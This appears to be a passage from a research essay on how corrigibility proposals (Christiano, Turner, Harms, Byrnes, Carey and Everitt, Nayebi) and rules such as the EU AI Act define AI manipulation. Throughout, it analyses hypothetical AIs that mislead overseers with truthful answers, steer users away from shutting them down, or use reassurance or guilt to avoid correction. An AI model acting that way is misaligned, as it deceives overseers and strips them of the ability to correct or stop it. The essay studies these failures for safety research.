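Armstrong was responding to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who answered in the comments on Armstrong's post. Christiano thinks one can ask what the AI is trying to achieve, and so doesn't have to choose between surface features of its behaviour and long-term outcomes. Suppose his AI is talking to him in order to make him value X. If he asks about its purpose and it answers honestly, he will tell it not to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't currently endorse, and a corrigible AI will stop. If it answers dishonestly, further questions will probably reveal an inconsistency, unless it constructs an elaborate set of lies. Such questions should therefore show whether the AI is behaving corrigibly or going to great lengths to mislead him. He sees no blurry cases between the two, so he is optimistic about a definition along these lines, although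 he adds that the comment may not capture his intuition perfectly.

The words "currently endorse" refer to the overseer's own ideals, in this case his ideal of how other people may influence him. He can have a firm view about that without knowing what he should end up believing about X. The AI doesn't need to know his view in advance, since he can state it once he hears what the AI is doing.

Asking about the AI's purpose also works better than asking whether it is manipulating anyone, because an AI with bad ideals can truthfully say no by its own standard. If an overseer asks what it is trying to achieve, the truthful answer may be that it is trying to make her worry less, and she can object to that. But she has to think to ask, and an overseer as deferential as the submissive wife might approve of the answer.

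Armstrong replied that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful answers, especially if manipulating them serves the AI's goals. If an AI in the valet's position were asked what it was trying to achieve, it could truthfully say that it was helping the billionaire to write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified. Christiano's follow-up questions are meant to deal with this, but for them to work, the billionaire would have to ask about the order of the photos.

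Wei Dai, another participant, described an AI that hides nothing. It tells Christiano that he probably should value X, according to its best understanding of moral philosophy, and offers to go through the main arguments on both sides. But its understanding is biased, and by making the arguments easy to follow, it also makes them very convincing. He could question it for as long as he liked, get honest answers, and still end up with the wrong values.

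The AI thinks it is improving his values and he endorses its methods, so neither the AI's ideals nor his count against it. An objective standard counts against it if that standard ignores intention and covers rational argument, but then the AI is in the same position as the health visitor who relied on bad research. Christiano accepts the consequence, saying that people can also get moral questions wrong by themselves and that his goal is an AI that tries to help them in the way they want to be helped.

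Dai also asked whether the AI should answer to the user as he was at the start or as he is now. Christiano chose the current user. Dai worried that the standard then moves whenever the AI moves the user, so small errors could compound. The user may also have only a vague idea of how he wants his values to change, in which case the AI's own tendencies will largely determine how they change. The possessive boyfriend's second year is a small human example. Christiano agreed that these were open problems, but gave them a lower priority than making AI corrigible. He thought it plausible that compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and other changes of the last few centuries have done more than AI will to change people's values in unendorsed ways.

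Rohin Shah suggested in the same discussion that corrigibility concerns the AI's motives as well as outcomes. He counts an AI as corrigible if it talks to the billionaire about charities' administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not if it does so because charities would then be easier for it to evaluate. This excludes ulterior motives but not a misguided wish to help. Shah adds that the AI should ideally tell the billionaire about all the approaches that might convince him and ask which he would endorse. This addition makes the standard depend on the target's ideals again.

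### Letting a third party decide

In some designs, the AI's overseer and its user are different people. A participant in a related online discussion argued that no objective standard separates manipulation from education or helpful information, so overseers will have to apply their own view or their understanding of the user's view. Suppose a man asks an AI to help him survive, and it converts him to a religion, partly because a church would give him a support group. The overseer regards this as religious education, so the AI's training doesn't discourage it, and the man is manipulated by an AI that was trying to help him.

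Here the standard belongs to someone with power over the manipulator, rather than to the manipulator or the target. That gives some protection against an AI with strange ideals, since it can't excuse itself by appealing to them. But it exposes the man to the overseer's mistakes about religion or about him. When the AI is influencing the overseer herself, she is also the target, so this becomes the target-ideals reading, and the AI may have changed her view of where education ends and manipulation begins.

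The premise that there is no objective standard is also stronger than the argument needs. Even if there were one, an overseer could only train an AI to follow her best estimate of it.

### Non-obstruction and shutdown instructability

Alex Turner's idea of non-obstruction, which he posted in November 2020, avoids picking out one ideal. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if switching it on doesn't make people worse at achieving any goal in the set, supposing that goal were theirs:

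*V*ₚ(on) ≥ *V*ₚ(off) for every *P* in *S*

Here *S* is the set of goals, and *V*ₚ is how well things go by the standard of goal *P* when people act as they would if they had that goal.

This differs from testing every candidate level of concern because fear counts only through its effect on what the overseer achieves. Suppose an overseer is deciding on a launch and may care most about either safety or the deadline. With invented scores out of 10, an accurate report of a problem raises her score from 5 to 8 if she cares most about safety. If she cares most about the deadline, she reads the report, launches anyway and scores 9, as she would have without it. The report passes on both goals, even if it makes her more worried than she wants to be. But if she cares most about the deadline and the AI writes the report so alarmingly that she panics and postpones the launch, her score might fall to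 4, and the AI has obstructed her. Accurate information therefore usually passes, and so does pointless distress that doesn't affect what she achieves.

The standard here is the set of goals the target might have, and somebody has to choose that set. If it leaves out her actual goal, non-obstruction doesn't protect her. If it includes every conceivable goal, hardly any AI will meet the standard, because whatever an AI does will conflict with some goal. And if the AI persuades a deadline-minded overseer to care more about safety, she will probably be less successful at her original goal, whether the AI used honest arguments or a year of pressure. The target-ideals reading had the same problem with the bigot and his colleague when it used the target's present ideals.

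In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction and their own condition, shutdown instructability. They formally define it as a variant of corrigibility, which they describe as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". They prove that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, retention of human autonomy, and avoidance of harm to users.

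The problem is smaller if an AI only has to protect its overseer's instruction to shut down. It then needs to know which influences would spoil her decision to stop it, but not how she should feel about everything else. But a proof that users come to no harm has to assume some measure of harm, and it protects people only as far as that measure matches what is bad for them. Choosing the measure therefore involves choosing between the user's own standard and an objective one.

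Nayebi's more recent framework, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five separate objectives: deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact, and a limited reward for the task itself. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Only truthfulness directly concerns what people believe, and none of the five concerns relevance or fitting emotions. If an AI kept an overseer calm by choosing which true things to tell her, preventing this would depend on the other four objectives.

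### Harms and the freedom to correct

Max Harms proposed in June 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. Such an AI would work to empower its "principal", the person it answers to, to *freely* fix flaws in the AI's design, thinking and actions. Harms included "freely" to exclude an AI that controls the principal, secretly or openly, but the word leaves open which influences amount to control.

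*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* notes that Harms admits having no formal way to separate good counsel from manipulation. As a stopgap, Harms suggests penalising both, by comparing the person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. In the first section's notation, this makes *s*₀ the ideal. The distance is zero if the AI leaves the person's values alone, and any change increases it. Unlike Goodin's similar test, it doesn't require deception, so even a conversation about the history of philosophy could count against the AI, as Harms acknowledges.

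The stopgap could also prevent an AI from protecting its principal against other manipulators. If a propagandist would have changed her values if the AI did nothing, keeping them as they are departs from the baseline. Harms accepts this is a defect and suggests comparing over a very short time, so that the baseline is close to what she values now.

In a comment on the post, Harms explains that the penalty should apply only to changes in terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI may tell a woman that a shop is closed, since this changes only her plan to go there. It shouldn't change how much she cares about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering. The pig case is harder to judge, because a woman who has always cared about suffering might say that the stories changed only her beliefs about how pigs live, not her values. Someone then has to decide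 whether caring about pigs is a new value or an application of an old one, much as Casanova's critics had to separate general norms from their application.

Harms has since dropped the proposal's mathematical definition of power after finding that it would give an AI a reason to ruin the world, but still considers corrigibility a promising target.

### Byrnes on free will

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.*, posted in May 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks whether the concept of manipulation is sound enough to build into an AI. Byrnes argues that people intuitively think of a person's will as having no cause, and trace actions back to whichever will started them. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people feel that Bob's will caused the button press and that Ahmed was his instrument. But every human desire has causes, including hormones, upbringing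 and other people. The better an AI understands those causes, the less sense it will see in asking whether a decision was really the person's own.

Byrnes adds that the choice of word partly expresses approval, since people call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. People who learn to influence others skilfully mostly use that skill and think of it as inspiration or leadership. An AI that wanted both to avoid manipulation and to bring about some result might likewise shift people's norms gradually while regarding itself as a helpful adviser. Under the manipulator-ideals reading, such a sincere influencer would not count as manipulative.

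The point about free will is a weaker objection to ideal-deviation accounts. Noggle's test for Bob is whether he means to give Ahmed a false belief, and a belief can be false whatever caused it. One commenter replies similarly, describing deception entirely in terms of preferences, false or partial statements and their predictable effects. Byrnes answers that other parts of the post cover such descriptions, and that the passage on free will was partly meant to make readers consider that manipulation may have no precise definition. The difficulty returns when we ask where the ideal comes from. If the AI can predict how each of several conversations would change what an overseer considers ideal, her present ideals can look like just another thing to adjust.

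Byrnes considers using as the standard what a person would conclude with infinite time and good conditions for reflection. Influence would be counsel if it moved the person toward that conclusion and manipulation if it moved them away. Tarsney's test is similar but more modest. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but worries that the result of so much reflection may not be well defined, that a person might go mad before reaching it, and that an AI guided by it might not be corrigible now. Byrnes, who works on AI that learns somewhat like the brain, also doesn't know what training would produce such an abstract motivation.

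Another option is an AI that supplies information but doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes likes that this fits ordinary intuitions but rejects it, because an AI can't explain something new and difficult without caring whether its listener understands. On this view, the best use of advanced AI is to discover important truths and correct people who are wrong about them. A commenter proposes that the AI could aim for people to understand its evidence and arguments fully without aiming for them to reach a particular conclusion. If someone understood a good argument and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI wouldn't try to get around the prejudice. This distinction seems useful. It lets people keep their prejudices, but a standard designed for overseers may have to allow them to be wrong.

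A different commenter outlines, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center. It addresses the worry that an AI could win approval by changing the person who gives it. The AI would take an action only if the person's long-term future selves liked it on the whole, counting the selves that would exist after each action open to the AI. Suppose the AI could show her an advertisement so persuasive that she would want a world full of paperclips. The self who had seen the advertisement would approve, but most of the others would learn what that future looked like and hate it, so the AI wouldn't show her the advertisement. The standard is still the target's, but the AI can't control it through any single change to her. Someone has to decide how much weight each future self gets, and which selves to leave out because they went mad or were brainwashed.

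Byrnes also considers letting an AI learn people's overall sense of which interactions are good or bad, without defining manipulation. The worry is that the AI could slowly change that sense too. Some commenters are more hopeful. One argues that an AI told to avoid whatever its user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases, would do well enough if it really wanted to follow instructions. Another commenter replies that an AI could steer the user away from asking the question that would lead the user to shut it down.

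### Developers' rules and European law

Developers and legislators have had to write rules without a settled definition of manipulation. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It permits appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. This is close to Noggle's norms. Like Barnhill's published definition, it doesn't specify whose view of relevance counts, so Claude has to use its own during a conversation. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This would catch influence that the AI itself considers wrong, but an AI with self-serving ideals might be comfortable disclosing how it manipulates people.

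The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. This rule is mainly about whose purpose the influence serves. It clearly covers an AI that reassures an overseer to avoid being shut down, but less clearly one that reassures her for what it thinks is her own good, unless paternalism counts as an agenda.

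Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) combines several standards. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The comparison with what they would otherwise have decided resembles Goodin's test. The conditions of impaired ability and significant harm are closer to Hanna's objective standard, since neither depends on what the system or its victim thinks ideal. The article also covers techniques that distort behaviour unintentionally, so a provider can't avoid the prohibition by showing that it meant well. But because of the harm condition, the article probably wouldn't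 cover an AI that used a little guilt to keep its overseer from correcting it.

Researchers who test models for manipulation also have to choose a standard before they can score anything. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation in terms of undermining people's capacity to reason, which sets an objective standard for how people decide and leaves open what they should conclude. *CogManip* has a category for models that privately plan not to compromise, and this standard depends more on the model's own view. A model that really believed its position had no limitations could refuse to admit any without having such a plan.
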